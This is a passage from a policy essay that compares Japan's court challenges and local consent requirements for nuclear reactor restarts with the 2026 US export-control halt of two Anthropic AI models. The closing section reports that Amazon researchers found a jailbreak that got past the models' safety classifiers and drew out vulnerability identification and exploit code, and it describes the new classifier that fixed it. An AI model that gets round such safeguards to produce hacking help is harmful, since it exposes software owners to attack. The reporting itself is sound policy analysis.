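Residents who fail to persuade the NRA and the governor can still go to court. Between 2014 and 2022, Japanese judges ruled against reactors at the Ohi, Takahama, Ikata, Tokai and Tomari plants. At Takahama and Ikata, courts halted reactors that had both approvals and had already restarted.

### Two kinds of lawsuit

Residents can sue either the power company or the state. In a civil suit against the company, they argue that the reactor threatens their lives and health, and ask for an injunction against running it. In an administrative suit against the state, they ask the court to cancel the regulator's permit.

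An ordinary civil judgment does not bind the company until the appeals are over, as NEI Magazine noted of the Tomari ruling. A Fukui court ruled against Ohi 3 and 4 in May 2014, but Kansai Electric restarted both in the spring of 2018, before a higher court overturned the judgment. Residents can also ask for a provisional injunction, which takes effect immediately, so the company has to keep the reactor shut while it appeals.

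People who have no say in local consent can challenge a reactor in court. In March 2025 the Nagoya District Court ruled on a challenge to the permits for Takahama 1 and 2. According to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, the court let residents sue if they lived within 170 kilometres of the reactors. It reasoned that an accident could expose people at that distance to 20 millisieverts or more in a year and force them to leave home.

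### The Ikata standard

Judges take their approach from a case in which residents asked the courts to cancel the original permit for the Ikata plant in Ehime Prefecture. The residents lost, but the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992) set out how courts should review such permits.

Under this standard, a judge asks whether the agency's assessment contains "unreasonable aspects" rather than deciding afresh whether the reactor is safe. An assessment is unreasonable if the safety criteria were unreasonable, or if the agency relied on experts who made errors or omissions "that cannot be overlooked" in applying them. Judges apply current scientific knowledge, so a later discovery can undermine an old permit. The review covers only the reactor's basic design.

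The residents carry the main burden of proof. But the agency holds all the documents from the safety review, so it must first show that its criteria and reasoning were sound. If it can't, the court presumes that the assessment was unreasonable. American judges showed similar deference in 1985, when they asked only whether the TMI-1 decision was arbitrary. The Ikata residents had also cited the accident at TMI-2, but Japan's Supreme Court accepted the lower court's view that the accident did not undermine the plant's safety review.

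Residents rarely benefited from the Ikata standard before Fukushima. CNIC's *Nuclear Court Cases in Japan* listed no final victory for them. The Nagoya High Court had used the standard to rule that the licence for Monju, an experimental reactor, was invalid, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005.

The Supreme Court wrote the Ikata rule for permit cases. In a civil suit, the court decides whether the reactor poses a concrete danger to the people suing, and judges have disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Some have borrowed the Ikata rule and made the company show first that its reactor is safe. In a case about Onagawa 2, the Sendai District Court instead put the burden on the residents, according to the appeal judgment published by Courts of Japan. Who bears the burden can decide a case, because neither side can prove much about the largest earthquake or eruption a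 site may face.

### Four orders and what became of them

| Reactor | Order | Ground | Appeal | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Otsu District Court, 9 March 2016 | safety not guaranteed | Osaka High Court lifted the order on 28 March 2017 | restarted in 2017 |
| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, December 2017 | a major eruption of Mount Aso | the same court lifted the order in September 2018 | free to run; four courts dismissed later suits |
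| Tokai 2 | Mito District Court, 18 March 2021 | inadequate evacuation plans | company appealed to the Tokyo High Court | idle; safety works due to finish in February 2029 |
| Tomari 1, 2 and 3 | Sapporo District Court, 31 May 2022 | inadequate tsunami protection | still before the Sapporo High Court in December 2025 | Unit 3 has both approvals; restart planned for 2027 |

#### Takahama 3 and 4

A Fukui court had already barred the two Takahama reactors from restarting in April 2015. It found that an earthquake weaker than the one assumed under the safety standards could damage them. Kansai Electric got that order overturned and restarted Unit 3 on 29 January 2016. It restarted Unit 4 on 26 February, but an electrical fault shut the reactor down three days later.

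Meanwhile, 29 people in neighbouring Shiga Prefecture had asked the Otsu District Court for a provisional injunction. According to World Nuclear News' *Injunction remains on operation of Takahama reactors*, Judge Yoshihiko Yamamoto granted it after four hearings, ruling that the safety of the units could not be guaranteed even though the NRA had found that they met its standards. Kansai Electric had to shut down Unit 3. No Japanese court had stopped a running reactor before. A lower court had ordered Shika 2 to shut before the Fukushima accident, but World Nuclear News' *High court overturns Shika 2 shutdown order* reports that its operator won on appeal.

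The Otsu and Fukui judges went further than the Ikata standard, which required them to look for a serious flaw in the NRA's criteria or in how the agency had applied them. Yamamoto instead asked whether the reactors' safety was assured, which is close to the question the NRA had already answered.

Kansai Electric first had to take its objection to the Otsu court, where Yamamoto also presided, according to JAIF. The order therefore stood until the Osaka High Court lifted it more than a year after it was issued. The company had estimated that running both reactors would save $63 million a month, according to Enerdata. At that rate, the order cost up to about $800 million, though routine outages would have reduced the loss.

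#### Ikata 3

The Hiroshima High Court came closer to the Supreme Court's method. According to CNIC's *Hiroshima High Court’s ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant Unit 3*, it accepted the NRA's findings on earthquakes and terrorist attacks but rejected its finding on volcanoes. Mount Aso, a volcano on Kyushu, is about 130 kilometres from the Ikata plant. The order overruled a district court and was to last until the end of September 2018. World Nuclear News' *High court orders suspension of Ikata 3 operation* called it the first time a high court had overruled a lower court on a reactor restart.

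The same high court lifted the order in September 2018, a few days before it was due to expire, and Shikoku Electric restarted the reactor a month later. In January 2020 the court again barred the reactor from operating, partly because of Mount Aso, and in March 2021 it reversed itself again. In those three years the court changed its view of how much uncertainty about a rare eruption a company must rule out, though the volcanic risk had hardly changed.

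Residents have not won a case over Ikata 3 since then. Courts in Oita, Hiroshima and Matsuyama dismissed suits in 2024 and 2025, and a court in Iwakuni dismissed another in February 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor* (2026). The Iwakuni judge found that the magma under Mount Aso was not large in scale and that a massive eruption was not imminent. The Matsuyama plaintiffs have appealed to the Takamatsu High Court.

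#### Tokai 2

Tokai 2 had the NRA's approval but not local consent when the Mito District Court ruled against it. Judge Eiko Maeda started from "defence in depth", the principle that a plant needs several independent layers of protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts five. The first three are part of the plant's design, the fourth limits the damage from a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response, including evacuation.

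Maeda found nothing wrong with the first four layers and dismissed the residents' ten other complaints, including ones about earthquakes and volcanic ash. But she held that a serious gap in any one layer was enough to create a concrete danger. About 940,000 people lived within 30 kilometres, and the area was still far from having a realistic evacuation plan or the means to carry one out. Ban points out in *Judgement Handed down in Tokai Daini NPP Lawsuit* that the NRA had left evacuation planning to local governments. The Mito District Court barred the company from running the reactor in relation to 79 of the 224 plaintiffs and dismissed the claims of the rest. In practice, a win for even one plaintiff would have had the same effect on the reactor.

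Japan Atomic Power argued on appeal that the court had judged the plan too early, before it was finished, JAIF reported. The argument has some merit, because the reactor could not have started for years and the authorities might have finished the plan in that time. For the same reason, the ruling did the company little harm. Its president, Mamoru Muramatsu, said two months later that the company would do its best to get a regional evacuation plan issued.

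#### Tomari

The judges in the Tomari case ruled before the NRA had made a decision. Hokkaido Electric had applied for review in July 2013, and the agency still had not approved the reactors when the hearings closed (Sugasawa 2023, *公法判例研究*). The 1,201 plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the ground around the seawall could liquefy in an earthquake. The court found that the plant did not meet the required standard for tsunami protection. It barred operation of all three reactors but refused to order the company to remove the spent fuel or decommission the plant, according to the judgment published by Courts of Japan.

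The court therefore had no expert approval to overrule. The NRA has since approved Unit 3, and the company is building a new seawall, so the appeal judges may have to consider very different defences from those the district court saw. Governor Suzuki consented to the restart while the appeal was still open. If the company loses, it could be unable to run the reactor even with the new seawall, the NRA's approval and the governor's consent.

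### The higher courts return to deference

Judges can also disagree while applying the Ikata standard as written. In 2020 the Osaka District Court cancelled the permit for Ohi 3 and 4, the first such ruling since the Fukushima accident. Companies estimate the earthquake a fault could produce from the average of past earthquakes, but real earthquakes vary around that average. The dispute was about a sentence in the NRA's review guidelines that required reviewers to consider this variability. The court held that the NRA should have examined whether to add a margin to the average, but had not.

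The Osaka High Court reversed the ruling on 28 May 2026. It held that the sentence did not require that step and that Kansai Electric had allowed for the variability by using cautious figures elsewhere in its calculation, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026). The regulator had deleted the sentence in June 2022. The two courts reached opposite results from the same guideline, so following the Supreme Court's method does not make rulings predictable either.

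Other recent decisions have also gone against residents. In November 2025 a high court branch in Kanazawa refused to stop Mihama 3 and Takahama 1 to 4, calling the plaintiffs' claims "abstract risks" (Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Injunctions against Mihama, Takahama Nuclear Reactors* (2025)). In January 2026 the Fukuoka High Court rejected both a civil suit and a permit challenge over Genkai 3 and 4, according to Kyushu Electric Power's *Judgments Issued in the Appeal Trials of the Lawsuit Seeking an Injunction* (2026).

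Opponents of nuclear power think the courts have become too deferential. The San-in Chuo Shimpo, a regional newspaper, warned in an editorial on the Ohi ruling that a new "safety myth" might be forming. Nakagawa (2026), in *控訴理由書の勉強会*, notes by a lawyer for the Matsuyama plaintiffs, complains that the 484-page judgment against them devoted about two pages to the Fukushima accident. The page count is weak evidence, since the case was about a different plant. More seriously, he says the court copied its idea of adequate safety from an NRA document. If judges simply adopt the regulator's reasoning, their review adds no independent check.

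### A missing check, or judges in place of experts?

The case for court orders is strongest on evacuation. At Tokai 2 the court examined a layer of protection that no independent expert body had assessed. The Noto earthquake of January 2024 later gave more weight to concerns about evacuation. The lawyer Okawa (2024) points out in a presentation, *能登半島地震を受けて、原発事故時の避難計画の問題*, that the earthquake destroyed houses and cut roads. National guidelines rely on people being able to shelter indoors or drive away.

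But other courts have not adopted Maeda's reasoning. The Sendai High Court dismissed an appeal by sixteen people living between 5 and 30 kilometres from Onagawa 2, who based their case entirely on the weakness of the evacuation plan. In July 2026 the Kyoto District Court rejected a suit by some 3,400 people who argued, among other things, that the plans for Ohi ignored traffic conditions (Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* (2026)). The first plaintiffs sued in November 2012 and waited more than 13 years for a first ruling. Courts can fill the gap in the NRA's review, but so far they have done so only once, in a judgment that is under appeal or may still be reviewed by a higher court.

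The criticism that court orders are unpredictable applies better to Takahama and Ikata. World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors* reported that on 18 March 2021 one court cleared Ikata 3 to operate and another barred Tokai 2 from operating. A company could spend years satisfying the NRA and the governor, then lose a year of operation to an order that was overturned on appeal. In 2017, soon after the Otsu order, Aldrich and Fraser ranked courts among the most powerful obstacles to restarts, but higher courts have since removed much of that power.

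The same charge is weaker against the Mito ruling, because Maeda accepted the NRA's engineering findings and ruled on evacuation planning, which the agency had not examined. Ban wants regulators to include evacuation in the safety review. Judges could then ask whether an expert body had assessed the plan reasonably, as they do for earthquakes, instead of assessing it themselves.

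## What a second sign-off adds and costs

A Japanese reactor needs the NRA's approval to restart and, in practice, the prefecture's, whereas TMI-1 needed only the NRC's. In the 1980s, economists worked out how a second approval affects an organisation's mistakes, though they were studying companies and economies, not reactors.

### Two approvals and two kinds of mistake

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that the way an organisation combines its members' judgments affects how often it accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. They compared a hierarchy, where both judges must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", where either judge can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Japan's restart procedure is a hierarchy in this sense.

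Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator wrongly approves an unsafe plant 20% of the time and a prefecture does so 50% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals cuts the chance that an unsafe plant is approved from 20% to 10% (0.2 × 0.5). Suppose also that the regulator wrongly refuses a safe plant 10% of the time and the prefecture 30%. A safe plant then gets both approvals 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so requiring both raises its chance of refusal from 10% to 37%.

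| | Regulator alone | Both, judging independently | Both, if the prefecture copies the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plant approved | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Safe plant refused | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Whether this is a good trade depends on what share of the plants applying are unsafe. If 10 plants in 100 are unsafe, the second sign-off stops one more of them and blocks about 24 more safe ones. If 50 are unsafe, it stops five more and blocks 13 or 14 more safe ones. A country that has evacuated more than 100,000 people might accept either trade, but it should know what share of its applicants are unsafe when it decides.

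Independence here means that the prefecture is no more likely to miss a danger when the regulator has already missed it. Separate staff aren't enough to ensure this. At Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's selected earthquake data would probably have misled a prefectural panel as well as the NRA. If half of the regulator's wrong approvals come from false data that would also mislead the prefecture, and the prefecture catches half of the rest, the chance of approving an unsafe plant falls only from 0.20 to 0.15.

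The multiplication also fails if the two bodies examine different things. A regulator that doesn't look at evacuation will pass every plant whose only defect is a bad evacuation plan. The prefecture is then the only check, so the chance of wrongly approving such a plant is the prefecture's own 50%, not 10%.

Checking also uses resources, even when it reduces mistakes. In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the gains from evaluating projects more extensively against the cost of doing so.

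### What the governors checked

Governors and their expert panels have mostly relied on the NRA's findings about the reactors themselves, as they did in Shimane and Niigata. For plant engineering, Japan is therefore closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one.

The governors examined things the NRA had left out, mainly evacuation and the effect on the local economy. This was a new check, but not a very independent one, because Shimane Prefecture had helped write the evacuation plan that its governor then judged.

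Of the 18 reactors the NRA has approved, 17 have local consent, from eight prefectures. If each prefecture had a 30% chance of refusing, as in the example, all eight would agree only about 6% of the time. So either governors are less likely to refuse than that, or they refuse in some other way. Niigata's history suggests that the second explanation is partly right, because its governors postponed their answer for years without ever formally saying no. These agreements don't show whether governors missed anything, because nobody knows whether any of the 17 reactors is unsafe.

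Local consent has rarely changed the reactors themselves. The extra measures against contaminated water at Shimane, which Tottori requested, are a modest exception. Local consent has changed emergency plans more, although much of what Niigata obtained was still unbuilt in November 2026. It also changed the restart dates at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

The United States got a second opinion in another way, by building it into a single sign-off. Opponents of restarting TMI-1 could question the company's witnesses under oath, and they helped shape the conditions on restart. The Appeal Board, whose members were able to judge engineering, added its own scrutiny. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the board asked permission in June 1982 to examine three technical problems on its own initiative: the corroded steam generator tubes, possible cracks in some high-pressure nozzles, and possible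 distortion of parts that deliver emergency water to the generators. The commissioners dealt with all three outside the restart case. The staff found no cracks, and the third problem turned out not to apply to TMI-1. The tube corrosion was real, and one real problem out of three is a respectable result for a second reviewer.

### Where Japan's reactors stood in late 2026

Power companies have decided to scrap 21 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, including all ten in Fukushima Prefecture. The other 33 count as operable, although some have been idle for more than 15 years. The table below uses data as of 7 August from JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) and adds Chubu Electric's September withdrawal of its Hamaoka applications.

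| Position | Reactors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | at Sendai, Takahama, Ikata, Ohi, Genkai, Mihama, Onagawa, Shimane and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 15 |
| NRA approval and local consent, not yet restarted | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, Tomari 3 | 2 |
| NRA approval, waiting for local consent | Tokai 2 | 1 |
| Under NRA review | Tomari 1 and 2, Higashidori 1, Shika 2 | 4 |
| Refused by the NRA | Tsuruga 2 | 1 |
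| Application withdrawn | Hamaoka 3 and 4 | 2 |
| No application | eight others, five of them at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 8 |

In late 2026, Tokai 2 was the only reactor in Japan that had the regulator's approval but was still waiting for local consent. It could not have run even with consent, because its owner was still building the required safety works. JAIF's August list gave December 2026 as the completion date, but in October the company told the regulator that the work would last until February 2029. Lack of local consent alone was therefore not keeping any reactor shut, though it could again when Tokai 2 is ready.

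### Which obstacle caused the delay

Based on JAIF's dates, restarted reactors took a median of about two years to get from application to the NRA's first approval, and another 18 months to reach commercial operation. The first stage took from 13 months to nearly eight years, and the second from ten months to more than eight years. These medians understate how long the process takes because they exclude reactors that have not finished it, such as Higashidori 1 and Shika 2, which have been under review since 2014.

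The next table splits the wait differently for five reactors, using the date when each one resumed generating power.

| Reactor | Application to NRA's first approval | Approval to governor's consent | Consent to power generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | 1 year 2 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| Onagawa 2 | 6 years 2 months | up to 10 months | about 4 years |
| Shimane 2 | 7 years 9 months | 8½ months | 2 years 7 months |
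| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 4 years 3 months | 8 years | 2 months |
| Tomari 3 | 12 years 1 month | over 4 months | planned for 2027 |

These figures do not show who caused the delay, because companies kept building while they waited for the governor. A fairer test is whether the reactor could have run sooner without a particular obstacle. By that test, the governor's consent clearly did not delay Sendai, Onagawa or Shimane. The Japanese edition of JAIF's list shows that the NRA approved each reactor's detailed design only after the governor had agreed. The eight years at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 also overstate the delay caused by the governor. The NRA did not approve the detailed design until September 2024, so late consent delayed the restart by only about half a year there, and by a year or more at Unit 7.

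Dividing the blame between the NRA and the companies is harder, because the review period includes both the time the agency spent checking an application and the time the company spent fixing it. The twelve-year review of Tomari 3 dealt largely with geological faults that the company struggled to evaluate. A faster regulator might have asked for better data sooner, but the company would still have had to produce it.

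Delays caused by construction are easier to attribute. Paraskova (2026), in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, reported that a construction problem had pushed back the second restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, eleven months after Niigata agreed to it. Pressure from the national government has not prevented such delays either. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the prime minister announced that nine reactors would be back by the winter of 2022 and seven more by the summer of 2023. The government missed that target, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

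Court orders should have the effect that is easiest to measure, because they stopped reactors that were otherwise ready, but at Ikata 3 another obstacle followed directly. Court orders covered most of 2018, when the reactor ran at 17% of its capacity, and most of 2020, when it produced nothing. The Hiroshima High Court allowed it to run again on 18 March 2021. The five-year deadline for its anti-terrorism facility fell within days, because the NRA had approved the reactor's construction plan on 23 March 2016, and the company did not have the facility ready until October. Without the court order, the reactor would have run in 2020 but would still have been idle for much of 2021.

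This evidence fits Koppenborg's view that the NRA and the lawsuits were the main causes of slow restarts. It suggests that governors played a smaller part than Aldrich and Fraser argued in 2017, when few reactors had completed the process. TMI-1 is also evidence against blaming the second sign-off, because Pennsylvania's governor had no vote and the shutdown order still lasted nearly six years. The commissioners attributed their slow review to events and information that had emerged since the hearing record first closed in 1981. By contrast, Sendai 1 obtained both of its approvals and started up 25 months after Kyushu Electric applied.

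### The cost in money

GPU Nuclear estimated in 1985 that each month of delay cost TMI-1's customers $6.7 million. At that rate the whole shutdown order would have cost about $475 million, but that overstates the cost of regulatory delay because the reactor couldn't have run while its steam generators were under repair. The restart involved no political sign-off, so none of the cost came from one.

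Japan's bill was much larger. In 2012 the industry put the cost of extra fuel at about $40 billion a year, but that figure covered the whole national shutdown, and nearly all the reactors involved still lacked a regulator's approval. Japan's gas-fired generation has fallen every year since 2017, and gas imports have fallen with it. EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency, attributes this to both the returning reactors and the growth of renewables, mainly solar.

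The cost of the second sign-off alone is much smaller. TEPCO expected to earn an extra 100 billion yen a year from running two units at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Losing half a year of Unit 6 and one year of Unit 7 would therefore cost about 75 billion yen ($480 million), somewhat less than the 100 billion yen TEPCO promised Niigata over ten years. This rough estimate assumes that the two units are equally profitable and that both would have run smoothly.

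### Deaths from dearer and scarcer electricity

Some economists argue that the shutdown also killed people. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi made the best-known estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Electricity prices rose after the accident as companies replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and rose more in some regions than others. The economists used those differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Earlier research had attributed about 1,230 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi.

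The mechanism is plausible, because people who can't afford heating are more likely to die in a cold spell. But the earthquake changed a lot besides the price of electricity, and world fuel prices also affected what households paid. The comparison with the evacuation is weaker still, because those deaths had already happened and no decision about the remaining reactors could have prevented them. The relevant comparison is with the accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, and nobody knows how many there would have been. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more coal, oil and gas.

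Researchers disagree about whether saving electricity in summer increased deaths. Japan's government ran campaigns urging people to use less electricity, with different targets in different regions. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used those targets to estimate the effect on mortality and found that the campaigns increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Appeals and other non-financial incentives explained most of the saving. The news site Context reported the study's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year, mostly among elderly people.

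Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017), in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, expected a similar result but found the opposite. They used data from 2008 to 2012 to compare how deaths varied with temperature in each prefecture before and after the earthquake. In the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most, heat-related deaths fell by 5–9%. In Tokyo, larger daily cuts made no significant difference to heat deaths. Their data include only two summers after the accident, while He and Tanaka's estimate covers 2011 to 2015, and the two teams measured energy saving differently. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not why one team found an increase in deaths and the other a decrease. Whether there were any extra heat deaths, and how many, remains unsettled.

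Even the highest of these estimates is almost no evidence against requiring local consent. The first reactor to pass the NRA's review did so in September 2014, and Kagoshima's governor agreed to its restart within two months. Before then, the clearest case of local opposition delaying a restart was at Ohi in spring 2012, and that delay lasted about two months. If the shutdown did cause these deaths, the decision to keep every reactor idle while Japan rewrote its rules was responsible.

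### Safety after the restarts

TMI-1 ran until September 2019 without a serious accident. It used its repaired steam generators until its owner replaced them in 2009, which supports Frederick Bernthal's view that the repair was sound.

The absence of an accident is weak evidence that a reactor is safe, because serious accidents are rare even at bad plants. Suppose a good reactor has one chance in 10,000 of a core-damaging accident each year, and a reactor ten times as dangerous has one in 1,000. The good one would have a 99.7% chance of running for 34 years without such an accident, and the dangerous one about a 97% chance. TMI-1's 34-year record therefore hardly helps to show which kind of reactor it was.

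Japan's 15 restarted reactors have accumulated a little over 100 reactor-years since they resumed generating, including routine outages, and none has had an accident like Fukushima's. On the same assumptions, 15 good reactors would go this long without such an accident about 99% of the time, and 15 dangerous ones about 90% of the time. The restarted reactors also ran at an average of 85% of capacity in 2025, but that measures reliability more than safety.

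The extra backup power and tsunami protection that the NRA's 2013 standards require directly address known causes of the Fukushima meltdowns, so it is reasonable to believe they reduce the risk, even without another accident to test them. Governors may have made companies more careful about meeting those standards, but nobody has shown this.

### Does a second sign-off make people trust the result?

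Bernthal thought more public hearings would make people more willing to accept TMI-1's restart. Supporters of local consent hope for a similar effect, since residents may trust a decision more if someone they elected took part in it.

National opinion in Japan has moved towards restarts. In February 2023 an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found 51% in favour and 42% against, the newspaper's first majority in favour since the accident. The sharp rise in electricity prices after the invasion of Ukraine is a more likely cause than anything governors had done. People can also support a restart without trusting the company. In Niigata's survey of September 2025, far more people were worried about TEPCO than ruled out a restart.

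That survey came two months before Governor Hanazumi's decision, so it can't show whether his consent reassured anyone. Researchers would have to ask people the same questions before and after a governor's decision, and compare their answers with those from a prefecture where no decision was made. Events at one plant can also affect opinion about all of them. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an overview from the Japanese website Nippon.com, reported that the Hamaoka fraud had revived public distrust of nuclear power, though it gave no polling figures.

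The evidence that people want a second approval is stronger than the evidence that they trust the officials who give it. Most respondents in the 2019 Shizuoka survey opposed restarting a reactor with only the NRA's approval, but they did not generally trust local politicians to decide either.

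## Who has halted and released frontier AI so far

No US statute authorizes a regulator to license frontier AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to force two models out of use, and it worked out how to end the halt only after starting it. AI companies have also halted work voluntarily, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had legal power to take models off the European market.

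### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, to help them defend software against hackers. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of these safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem with White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix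 the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the order at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back when he realised the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick told him this was the goal.

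The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The first was the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was the power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

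The department had never treated remote use of an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring such access under export control. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The controls lasted only 18 days, so a court had little time to rule.

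Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a problem. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". The NRC's first order against TMI-1 also gave almost no reasons, but within six weeks the commissioners had published their concerns and the conditions for restart.

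### What the government knew

The technical dispute was about how much the jailbreak made available. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, and systems from two competitors.

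Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw one company's models while leaving everyone else's in use.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not review this order, and Kessler said they did not have to.

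A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. If officials first heard of the jailbreak from Jassy's call, they had about a day to run them before Lutnick's letter went out. That may be long enough to confirm that a jailbreak works, but it is a short time to compare the model with its competitors, which Anthropic thought was the decisive test.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Concern about foreign users fits the legal grounds in Lutnick's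 letter better than a jailbreak does.

The administration had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Published reasons for the June order would have helped outsiders judge whether it was connected to this dispute.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days. By 16 June the talks had stalled, and the company had no published list of required repairs to work from. The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and that it had to make more.

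The main fix was a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick ordered the halt.

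The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", in a letter that Semafor obtained and quoted in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on which further organisations could use Mythos 5.

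Lutnick did not define "appropriate safeguards". The NRC's "reasonable assurance" is also a loose standard, but the commissioners had to explain in public how the evidence met it, and the Third Circuit then reviewed their explanation. The public learned of Lutnick's letters because journalists saw copies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) drew on one of the letters but left unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

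The final letter rested partly on promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. The NRA had also made TEPCO's restart depend on promises, but it wrote them into operating rules it could inspect and enforce. A company has much less idea what would trigger another halt when the condition is "circumstances change."

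### A framework that nobody has published

Ten days before the halt, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. In it, he asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

OpenAI then limited a release at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it publicly as planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could not treat such requests as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports this. He told Congress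 that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed details the public still did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish opponents, for example by giving one party's campaign a new model before the other's. He has no evidence that this has happened, but without published rules, a company would struggle to prove that officials had treated it unfairly.

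### Companies that stopped themselves

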